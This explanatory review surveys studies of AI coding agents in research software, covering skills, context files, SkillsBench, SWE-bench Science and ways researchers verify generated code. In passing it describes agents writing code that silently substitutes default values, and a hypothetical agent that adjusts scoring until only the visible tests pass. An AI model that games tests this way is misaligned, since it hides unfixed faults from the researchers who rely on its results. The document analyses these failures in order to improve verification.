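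This method works only if the slow version is right. An agent that misunderstands the science can write the same mistake into both versions, so a person who knows the field should read the slow one. Matsen also recommends processing a small subset of the data with a separate, readable program, and checking facts that must hold for the full dataset, such as the number of sequences in the output. Another rule in Matsen's CLAUDE.md is that code should stop with an error when something unexpected happens, because models tend to write code that substitutes a default value and continues.

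Statistical programs can also be tested on simulated data. The bayesm team chose parameter values at random, simulated data from them, ran the sampler on that data, and ranked each true value among the sampler's draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct sampler produces evenly spread ranks. This exposed a second error in the new sampler, which comparisons of average values had not revealed. The test can't show whether the statistical model suits the real data, because the simulated data comes from the model itself.

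### How researchers check generated code

Few researchers seem to use checks like these. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from researchers, most of them at US universities. Each described one programming task and how the researcher had judged the AI tool's work. The percentages below refer to the 506 accounts with enough detail, and an account could mention several checks:

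| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

These figures may be too low, since people don't mention everything they do. Light checks are sometimes enough. For example, a researcher who asks for different colours in a chart only has to look at it. But researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task alone.

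O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that involve only the researcher and the tool, such as running the code, from checks that use independent evidence, such as a reference program or a colleague. The survey dates from July and August 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool. A coding agent usually runs its code before handing it over, so running it again adds little. An agent's user most needs to add the independent checks, which were already rare.

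## SkillsBench: expert-written skills tested across 87 tasks

Several of the projects above compared an agent with and without added guidance, but each covered one library, program or field. The benchmark *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of skills across many kinds of work. Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate across 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, and on the natural science tasks from 42.0% to 70.8%.

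### The same task with and without skills

Each task has instructions, data files, a reference solution and tests. The agent works in a fresh container, with a folder of skills in one condition and without it in the other. The instructions, data, tests and computing resources are the same in both conditions, so a difference in pass rate comes from the skills or from chance.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. In one task about earthquakes and plate boundaries, an agent found the right earthquake and used the right distance formula, but used a wrong coordinate for the boundary. It calculated a distance of 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km and failed the task, although it passed seven of the eight tests.

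Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted each task three times in each of two conditions, which makes $18\times87\times2\times3=9{,}396$ runs. They estimate that 53 of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours without AI, and that 28 would take longer.

If a skill contained the answer to its task, the benchmark would measure copying. To prevent this, Li and colleagues required every skill to cover a class of problems and to be written independently of the benchmark. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to decide whether to open one. An automated check searched the skills for task-specific file names, constants, command sequences and expected outputs, and a maintainer then reviewed each submission. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of the 400 submissions.

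This review also makes skills look more useful than they are in general. Maintainers ran candidate tasks with and without skills, and rejected those where the skills made no measurable difference. The accepted skills were also better than most, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills as a whole.

### Where skills helped most

All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains also differed between fields. A field that starts with a high pass rate has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

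$$g=\frac{p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}}{1-p_{\text{without}}}$$

For natural science,

$$g=\frac{0.708-0.420}{1-0.420}=\frac{0.288}{0.580}\approx 50\%$$

so the skills closed about half the gap between the agents' original pass rate and a perfect score. The last column below applies the same formula to each field's average pass rates:

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
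|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
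| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Normalised gain can exaggerate small improvements near the top of the scale. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% also has a normalised gain of 50%.

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where training data contain few examples of the procedure, which would explain why science gained more than software engineering. The benchmark didn't test this explanation directly, and the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Four of the 14 science tasks gained between 56 and 67 points each and accounted for over 60% of the field's total gain. The other ten gained about 15 points on average. In software engineering, one task gained 93 points and accounted for half the total gain, while the other 15 gained about 6 points on average. Science still gained more, but a different set of 14 science tasks could easily give a much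 larger or smaller average than 28.8.

Across the 18 combinations, the agents opened at least one skill in about 73% of the runs where skills were available. The harness affected this rate. In Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of its runs, and its pass rate with skills was 60.8%. In OpenHands, it opened one in only 54% of its runs, and its pass rate with skills was 52.8%. A research group that writes a good skill should therefore check that its agents open it.

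The results also bear on whether to add guidance or switch to a better model, a question that came up with the Starsim exam. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills passed 47.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 45.7% that Claude Opus 4.8 passed without them. But skills raised GPT-5.4 Mini only from 29.9% to 41.4%, so switching to GPT-5.5, which passed 51.5% without skills, would have helped more.

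### What a science skill supplied

In one task, the agent must use streamflow data from the US Geological Survey to identify stations at risk of flooding. The pass rate was 1.9% without skills and 68.5% with them. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a skill that specified the Python functions to use and the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which is the Survey's standard way of estimating how often floods of a given size occur. Without the skill, agents tried simple cut-offs or fitted the wrong distribution.

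Public copies of two of the task's skills describe a different approach, so the task may have changed between versions. Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench flood-detection* covers comparing water levels with flood thresholds, and its *Skillsbench nws-flood-thresholds* explains how to get those thresholds from the US National Weather Service.

The threshold skill includes a list of problems with the downloaded file, reproduced in MCP Directory's *nws flood thresholds*. The data have 44 columns but only 43 headings, so the agent has to cut each row to fit. A value of −9999 means a station has no threshold, and an agent that took it as a real water level would conclude that the station was always flooded. Station numbers have eight digits and can begin with zero, so a program that reads them as ordinary numbers drops the zero and can't match the stations.

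A hydrologist who has used the file would know all this, but a textbook on floods wouldn't mention it. It is a small example of tacit knowledge that someone has written down.

Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the skills for these tasks often contained such details. Some included a working script with sensible default values, and others named the right data source, specified a file format or stated a condition that a correct answer must meet. Specific descriptions helped agents recognise that a skill was relevant.

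The tests checked some of these details. That is reasonable if a test reflects a real requirement, such as a format that another program has to read. But it also means that a skill can raise the score without making the agent better at the science.

### Short skills and long inputs

Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their skill instructions:

| Length of instructions | Tasks | Gain in points |
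|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Gains followed a similar pattern as the number of skills increased. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation.

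The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. The comprehensive group has only five tasks, and the table compares different tasks rather than long and short skills for the same task. Authors may write longer skills for tasks that are harder to explain.

Other research does show that long inputs can weaken a model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a 2025 paper, tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. It dropped similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the model to repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss.

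*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found a related problem in long searches, where four leading models gave up or offered uncertain, wrong answers well before the context window was full.

The median public skill has instructions of about 1,200 tokens, much shorter than the inputs whose length usually causes concern. But the SkillsBench settings list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, with the oldest turns dropped first. If that limit applied throughout, a long skill could have displaced other useful text, and length might matter less in harnesses with larger limits.

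Two experiments changed how the guidance was presented while keeping its content as similar as possible. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks as general principles, procedures or detailed checklists. Every version improved scores compared with having no skill, by 27 to 31 points with GPT-5.5 and by 18 to 26 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. Using checklists instead of principles made no clear difference, nor did adding a worked example. However, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 8 to 16 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from either.

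*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a skill written as one flat file with a version that had a short main file pointing to separate references. On 82 tasks, GPT-5.4's pass rate was 29.0% without a skill, 42.0% with the flat file and 46.1% with the divided version. The 4.1-point difference between the two versions had a margin of error of 6.0 points, so it could be due to chance.

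Dividing the material led agents to open an average of 3.85 parts of a skill per run instead of 1.18, and to return to them later in the task. In natural science, this extra reading didn't lead to more passes. On a task about finding a planet's orbital period, for instance, agents read and used the references on preparing the data and searching for periodic signals, but their answers still weren't as accurate as the task required.

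These experiments suggest that having the right information matters more than its exact layout. It still makes sense to keep skills short, because doing so has little downside and leaves more room for the agent's work.

### Thirteen tasks where skills hurt

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. Li and colleagues compared transcripts with and without skills and describe three patterns, with three example tasks for each. Each task had $18\times3=54$ runs per condition, so the percentages translate into small numbers of runs:

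| What went wrong | Task | Change in points | Net passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill prescribed a needlessly heavy method | `adaptive-cruise-control` | −5.6 | 3 |
| | `r2r-mpc-control` | −5.6 | 3 |
| | `dynamic-object-aware-egomotion` | −1.9 | 1 |
| The skill replaced a better approach the agent already had | `exam-block-sequencing` | −7.4 | 4 |
| | `econ-detrending-correlation` | −5.6 | 3 |
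| | `python-scala-translation` | −1.9 | 1 |
| The skill required a tool or format the agent couldn't debug | `suricata-custom-exfil` | −7.4 | 4 |
| | `mars-clouds-clustering` | −5.6 | 3 |
| | `fix-erlang-ssh-cve` | −3.7 | 2 |

In the two control tasks at the top, the skills steered agents towards elaborate optimisation when a simpler method could have produced a valid answer. In the second group, agents followed a general recipe when direct coding or debugging would have worked better. In the third, agents got stuck on an unfamiliar framework before producing a correct result. Skills did slight harm on the Mars task, which involves grouping observations of clouds, even though it belongs to natural science, the field with the largest average gain.

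A loss of four passes in 54 could easily be chance, and the other losses are smaller, so the evidence for the three patterns comes from the transcripts rather than the scores. The harm was also small compared with the benefits, since the ten most improved tasks gained an average of 67 points. However, one model could have lost more than the average over 18 combinations suggests.

Li and colleagues attribute all three patterns to skills that contain one correct procedure but no guidance on when it is unnecessary. They recommend including each skill's expected cost, the cases it doesn't cover and a simpler fallback. For example, the writer of a melting-point skill could note that two-phase coexistence is for calculating a new value, and that someone who only needs the melting point of pure aluminium should look it up.

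### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent could write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote a skill, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. Nobody corrected these drafts, whereas Starsim's developers had corrected theirs.

| Combination | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
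|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The benchmark's first version, whose results Jiang and colleagues quote, reported a drop of only 1.3 points. Its average gain from expert-written skills was 16.2 points, close to the current 16.6. The current version, which *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) identifies as the fourth, uses different models and a revised set of tasks.

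Some self-written skills presented mistakes as fact. For a task about finding an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion factor of 1,000. In the second session, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and the mass was wrong by the same factor. The expert-written skill warned against this assumption, although the maintainers later changed the test to accept answers in millimetres as well, so the data may have been ambiguous. In another task, on measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written skill left out a cross-check from the expert's version, and its range of plausible results was too wide to catch a bad answer.

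In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skill sometimes used up effort needed for the task. With Codex and Gemini CLI, agents often never opened the skill, which can explain why there was no gain but not why results fell below those of agents with no skills. Some runs were missing, and if they counted as failures, they could account for about 1 to 3 points of the drop. The rest of the drop has no clear explanation because Li and colleagues examined only a few transcripts.

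### Automatically refined skills

Agents do better when they can test and revise a skill. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent improves skills for another. It runs the current skill on practice tasks, reads the record of what went wrong, and writes one or two revised versions. It then scores them and sends them to a separate reviewing agent, which rejects changes that have no substance or that the working agent never uses. The system can try up to four new versions of each skill.

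The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, and the system had already improved them in the same way. In one case, it detected that it had accepted a revision that left the original fault in place. It added a rule to check whether a revision that only tied with the old version had made progress on that fault before accepting it.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using Codex with GPT-6 Luna:

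| Skills | All 83 tasks | Natural science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| Self-written, without refinement | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Expert-written | 56.4% | 67.1% |
| Refined, original instructions | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| Refined, improved instructions | 60.7% | 57.1% |

Tao and colleagues counted partial credit as a pass, so these figures aren't comparable with the 50.5% in the main SkillsBench results. In the table, automatically refined skills scored 4.3 points higher overall than expert-written ones. Much of that lead came from five mathematics tasks, where the pass rate was 92% with the refined skills and 40% with the expert-written ones. Without those five tasks, the lead would be about 1.2 points.

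In natural science, the experts' skills were still 10 points ahead. Improving the refinement instructions didn't help there either, although the drop from 60.0% to 57.1% means little with only 14 tasks. It may be harder to discover an undocumented scientific convention from failed attempts than to fix a program that exports the wrong shape.

The refining agent also had an advantage in the comparison because it could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, while SkillsBench's contributors had to write their skills independently of the benchmark. In one example, the agent found that a 3D-export skill was putting parts in the wrong place. It took the correct rule from the program that generated the expected answers, wrote a script, and passed all five final attempts.

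A laboratory could use the same method if it had practice problems with answers it trusted. The cosmology agent had a reference program that could supply them. Many research questions have no such source, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable automatic scoring.

### Is it the content, or just more text?

SkillsBench compares agents that have skills with agents that get no extra text, so some of the gain could in principle come from the added text regardless of its content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they need a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Skills that agents wrote for themselves performed poorly, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't help, but those skills had other problems too.

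Two other studies included such a control. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested nine model configurations on 56 tasks in data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with a model-written data-science skill and 66.9% with an equally long skill about setting up office supplies. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Each model had only one prompt and couldn't run code or correct itself, and the models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for current agents.

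*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp difference between tasks models could already do and tasks that required information they lacked. On general programming and data tasks, models did no better with skills found by keyword search than with irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% with no skills, 83% with retrieved skills and 84% with irrelevant ones.

The next 18 tasks required specific details from published studies, such as doses and instrument models. Four models scored zero on all 18, both without skills and with irrelevant text. With the right skill, they answered 61% to 78% correctly. The skill contained the answer, which SkillsBench forbids, so the test shows that models can use new information but not that they can apply a general method.

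Keyword search also scored zero on these tasks, even though the right skills were in the library. It searched only titles and returned unrelated guides. SkillsBench avoids this problem by giving each agent only the few skills for its task, so its results don't show how well an agent would choose from a library of thousands.

The choice of control text matters too. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compared a news-writing skill with general advice on the same activity that left out the specific rules under test. With one model, the general advice still changed the usages those rules covered. One usage appeared in 15 of 43 briefs with the advice and in one brief without it. A control meant to have no effect should therefore come from an unrelated activity, as Huang's office-supply skill did.

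In tests by Huang and by Sha and colleagues, irrelevant text left results roughly unchanged or slightly worse, so extra text is unlikely to explain SkillsBench's average gain of 16.6 points. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the written instructions and how much from the scripts that some skills include.

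## SWE-bench Science and context-file studies: when added guidance does not help

Expert-written skills raised pass rates on SkillsBench, most of all in natural science. Added guidance has done much less for agents that repair existing software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 119 repairs to scientific programs. The researchers ran two agents on 91 of them, with and without scientific guidance. With the guidance, one agent passed slightly fewer tasks and the other slightly more, and either change could be due to chance. Two studies of context files in ordinary software also found no significant gain, although a short guide helped agents use one company's library.

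### Repairing research software

The tasks come from 98 code repositories in 20 fields. Chemistry has 24 tasks, materials science 16 and biology 13, while six fields have one each. The programs average about 80,600 lines of code, so finding the fault is a large part of the work. The reference repairs add about 118 lines on average.

The agent receives a copy of the faulty program without the later history that would reveal the fix. It also gets a description of the problem, any definitions it needs, and some tests it can run. After the agent submits its repair, a separate container runs hidden tests that vary things such as the size of the data, the order of the inputs or the boundary conditions. In one task, a program should give the same energy for a crystal described in two equivalent ways. A repair could make the energies match in the visible example and still fail on another crystal.

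An attempt passes outright only if it passes every hidden test. These are the results for five of the eight agents:

| Model | Average score on visible tests | Average score on hidden tests | Tasks passed outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.2% | 78.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

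Claude Opus 5's drop from 96.6% to 47.9% overstates the decline, because the first figure is an average score and the second is all-or-nothing. Its average score falls to 75.1%. The visible tests are still a poor guide to quality, since Qwen3.5 matched Opus on them but passed fewer than a third as many tasks. A scientist who asks an agent to fix a program usually has only visible tests to go by.

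The agents rarely broke anything that already worked. About 97% of the hidden tests that passed before Opus's repairs also passed afterwards. Most of the lost marks came from faults that the repairs did not fix.

Tasks with more specific problem descriptions weren't always easier. Opus passed 65% of the tasks that asked it to investigate an unexplained discrepancy, but only 38% of those that started from a known bug. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the descriptions.

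### Four ways to fail

Xu and colleagues examined the failed attempts and assigned each one a main cause. They don't say which tasks failed in which way, so the examples here pair real tasks from the benchmark with plausible mistakes.

Some repairs start from a wrong scientific or mathematical idea. PyMC, a statistics library, has a distribution for $n$ effects that must add up to zero. Once $n-1$ of them are known, the last one is fixed, so the log-density is

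$$\log p(x)=-\frac{n-1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2$$

An agent that reused the formula for independent normal variables would write $n$ instead of $n-1$. The program would run, but a maximum-likelihood fit would underestimate the variance $\sigma^2$, by a third if there were three effects.

Other repairs remove a symptom but not its cause. AuToGraFS builds models of framework crystals by fitting molecular pieces into a repeating net. In one task, the agent must change the program so that the pieces can move in less symmetrical nets while preserving how they connect. An agent could instead adjust the scoring until the nets in the visible tests pass, but other nets would still fail.

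A repair can also be correct but incomplete. Osprey analyses magnetic resonance spectra, which show the chemicals in living tissue. For some scans it combines two or four partial spectra, each of which must have the correct sign. If an agent corrects the sign only in the code for one file format, the fault remains in the code for the others.

Finally, an agent may solve one case without applying the same principle to equivalent cases. For example, the pvlib library calculates how much sunlight reaches a solar panel. When it is 1 a.m. on 1 January in Tokyo, it is 4 p.m. on 31 December in Coordinated Universal Time. The calculated sunlight above the atmosphere must be the same for both timestamps because they refer to the same moment, but code that reads the day of the year directly from each timestamp gets two different days. A repair that handles only the time zone in the visible test can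 still give wrong results for others.

The counts for the two best agents are:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific idea | 24 | 18 |
| Poor investigation or surface-level repair | 2 | 10 |
| Repair missing from part of the system | 21 | 22 |
| Failure to generalise the science | 11 | 14 |
| Run or evaluation did not finish properly | 4 | 0 |
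| All failures | 62 | 64 |

Scientific guidance most directly addresses the failures in the first row. If it fixed all of them and changed nothing else, Opus would pass 81 of the 119 tasks (68%) instead of 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass 73 (61%) instead of 55. Even with that big improvement, each model would still fail at least three tasks in ten.

This is only a rough estimate because the causes overlap. An incomplete repair can also come from a gap in scientific knowledge, since an agent that understood why the sign of a spectrum matters might have looked for every place in the code that sets it.

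### Removing the scientific guidance

To measure what guidance contributes, Xu and colleagues used the 91 tasks in which they could separate it from the other material. In one condition they withheld:

- scientific principles, equations and assumptions;
- the properties that a correct result should have;
- diagnoses of the fault that relied on knowledge of the field;
- repair strategies based on the science.

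The agent still had the code, the working environment, the aim of the task, the observed symptoms, the input data and brief interface documentation. It also kept any scientific definitions needed to make sense of the task. The hidden tests stayed the same.

The guidance could draw on paper excerpts, expert advice and even the developers' own repairs, so a large benefit would not have been surprising. The results were mixed:

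| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without guidance | 33 of 91 (36.3%) | 15 of 91 (16.5%) |
| Passed with guidance | 29 of 91 (31.9%) | 21 of 91 (23.1%) |
| Passed only with guidance | 8 | 9 |
| Passed only without guidance | 12 | 3 |
| Average hidden-test score, without and with | 73.2%, 74.1% | 61.2%, 62.5% |
| Input tokens per task, without and with | 3.86 million, 3.70 million | 4.84 million, 7.40 million |

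A sign test shows how easily chance could produce these shifts. It uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If guidance made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 tasks changed and 8 of them favoured guidance. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{20}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\approx 0.50$$

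For DeepSeek-V4-flash, 12 tasks changed and only 3 went against guidance:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{12}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{12}\approx 0.15$$

If guidance had no effect, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.6 Sol's would still occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as DeepSeek's about one time in seven. Neither result shows that guidance changed the pass rate, but 20 and 12 tasks are too few to detect a small effect.

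Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may benefit more from guidance. The results support this only weakly, since comparing the two splits with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. With only two models, the difference could also come from something other than model strength.

With guidance, the average hidden-test score rose by about one point for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs were therefore no worse on average, though fewer of them were complete. Guidance reduced its input tokens by 4%, but any gain for DeepSeek, the weaker model, came with a 53% increase in input tokens.

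### Anchoring on a supplied explanation

Xu and colleagues inspected GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found signs that guidance could help or mislead. The guidance sometimes supplied a constraint that the faulty code didn't show, such as how a result should behave in a limiting case. But it could also cause anchoring, where the model settles on an early explanation and gives too little weight to later evidence. The researchers also describe agents relying on an explanation too soon and making changes beyond the scope of the problem.

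They give no detailed example of anchoring, but one of their tasks shows how it could happen. Pynite calculates how a structural frame bends under a load by solving

$$K\,u=f$$

where $f$ is the load, $u$ is how far each joint moves and $K$ describes the stiffness of the frame. An unstable frame has a singular $K$, so the equation has no unique solution. Because of rounding errors, a program may still return ordinary-looking numbers. The task is to make Pynite detect unstable frames reliably.

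Even if the guidance explains that singular matrices cause the problem, the agent might add a check to one solver, see the visible test pass and stop. But Pynite has separate solvers for dense and sparse matrices, and both need the check. The agent could also miss the case of an unstable frame with no load. If $f=0$, then $u=0$ solves the equation even though the frame is unstable, so the program can return zeros that look reasonable.

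The mistake in this invented attempt is hard to avoid because the explanation is true. Without that explanation, an agent might have compared the two solvers to find the cause, and so discovered the second fault. Guidance that listed the cases to check would be safer than guidance that only named a cause.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have used fewer tokens because it stopped too early, or equally because the guidance saved it some unnecessary searching. In the HepScript tests, models often copied unsuitable values from a related example, which is more direct evidence of a similar problem.

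### Context files in ordinary software

Most research on added guidance concerns general software, where developers often keep a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the repository. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no context files, and their own CtxBench has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written them.

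Each agent worked without a context file and with one that a model had generated. On CtxBench, it also worked with the developers' file. The average success rates across the four agents were:

| Tasks | No context file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | Not available |
| CtxBench | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the generated files ($p=0.87$ and $p=0.37$) nor the developers' files ($p=0.21$) made a significant difference compared with having no file. The developers' files did better than the generated ones ($p=0.038$), which is some evidence that human knowledge of a project helps. Generated files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and these increases were very unlikely to be due to chance.

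The averages hide a pattern similar to the one in SWE-bench Science. With the developers' files, the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, while the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 73.2% to 70.3%. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so this is only a hint that weaker models benefit more.

The agents acted on the context files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. This extra work explains much of the cost, but it rarely turned a failed repair into a successful one. Removing the testing instructions from generated files made GPT-5.2 cheaper to run without significantly changing its success rate.

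Descriptions of how the code was organised did not help agents find the right files. Agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with a context file as without one. Modern agents can list folders and search for names, so a description of the repository often repeats what they would find in a few seconds.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of supplying the guidance. The study used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent tried each task three times under each condition:

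| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference between 53.3% and 55.6% is one run out of 45. However, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true 30-point difference. In two of the repositories, the topic files also contained 10 to 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, so the third condition changed both the amount of guidance and the way the agent received it.

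The failed attempts help explain why the files made so little difference. Khatri looked at runs that failed only one to four tests, since supplying a single missing fact might have fixed them. In one task, the program was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In another task, the agent built a whole optimisation step for a compiler but introduced a bug. Khatri classes these as design and execution failures that a typical context file could not have prevented.

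One file did change how the agent worked. It warned that the full test suite of opshin, a compiler, takes more than 20 minutes. Without this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. That fell to 2.4 times with the whole file in the prompt and 1.7 times with the topic file. Its working time fell by about 24%. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis and had only five tasks to check it on, so the result needs to be replicated. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent can't tell that a test suite is slow until it has run it.

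Other studies disagree about context files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites evaluations in which context files improved success, shortened the work or made no measurable difference. Khatri suggests the choice of tasks may partly explain the disagreement. A task that an agent always passes or always fails can't show a benefit, and the informative tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other.

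### LangChain's short guide

The company behind LangChain got a more positive result with another of its libraries, LangGraph. *How to turn Claude Code into a domain specific coding agent* (Ishfaq, 2025) describes a test of Claude Code in four set-ups: with no additions, with an MCP server for the documentation, with a guide in CLAUDE.md, and with both. Claude Code attempted three programming tasks three times in each set-up.

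Access to the documentation raised the average score by about 10 points. The guide alone did better than the server alone, even though it covered only part of what the server offered, and using both did best. On one task, either set-up with the server cost about 2.5 times as much as the guide alone.

The agent's logs suggest why. When a task required details from two or three linked pages, the agent with only the server usually made one request and stopped at the main page. The guide listed further pages at the end of each section, and the agent with both the guide and the server used the documentation more often. The server also returned whole pages, which quickly filled the context window.

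The guide contained sample code and warnings about mistakes that LangChain's developers had often seen models make. One task was to write a program that pauses for a person's approval before saving a memory. LangGraph has an `interrupt` function for this, but several attempts used Python's `input()`, which waits for someone to type in a terminal. A warning about that mistake could prevent it where a general description of LangGraph might not.

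This is weaker evidence than the two studies of context files because it covers only three tasks, and LangChain wrote the guide, the tasks and the marking scheme. Part of the score, judged by a Claude model, rewarded the company's preferred ways of using LangGraph, which the guide taught. The result shows that a guide can make an agent follow a library's conventions, but gives less information about how often the finished programs worked.

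### Does guidance help only when it adds something new?

Gloaguen and colleagues propose that generated context files don't help because they repeat what is already in the repository. To test this, they generated the files and then deleted the Markdown documents, examples and documentation folder. With those gone, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7% across three agents and did better than the developers' files. This supports their explanation, although such a small gain on 138 tasks could be due to chance.

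The explanation also fits several other results. Official manuals made almost no difference to agents that could inspect a running desktop program. SkillsBench's science skills supplied details such as the faults in a particular data file, and the gains were much larger. LangChain's agents were using an outside library, so the files they were editing contained less of the information they needed.

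But LangChain's test also shows that agents don't always use the information available to them. The documentation server offered everything the agent needed, but the agent stopped after one page. A short guide helped by putting the important points in front of it. The warning about opshin's slow tests was useful for a similar reason, since the agent would have needed 20 minutes to discover the problem itself. The value of guidance depends on whether the agent would find the information in practice, and how much work that would take.

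The SWE-bench Science results are a more serious problem for the explanation. Its scientific guidance was, by definition, information that the agent could not get directly from the code or from running it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear benefit. The model may have already learned much of the science in training. Or it may have understood the science but failed to apply it throughout the program, as happened in about a third of its failures on the full benchmark.

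DeepSeek-V4-flash was the model that seemed to gain from guidance, even though only 23 of its 91 failures in the main test came from a wrong scientific idea, while 48 came from incomplete repairs. If the gain is real, the suggested repair strategies may have helped more than the scientific facts, by directing the agent to parts of the program it would otherwise have missed.

In most cases, then, guidance probably has to contain new information to help. The agent also has to be failing because it lacks that information, and it has to be able to act on it. A research group can easily check why its agent fails by running it without guidance. If the agent uses the wrong unit or doesn't know a file format, a line in the context file is likely to help, but if it leaves a repair half-finished, it is more likely to need a better test.

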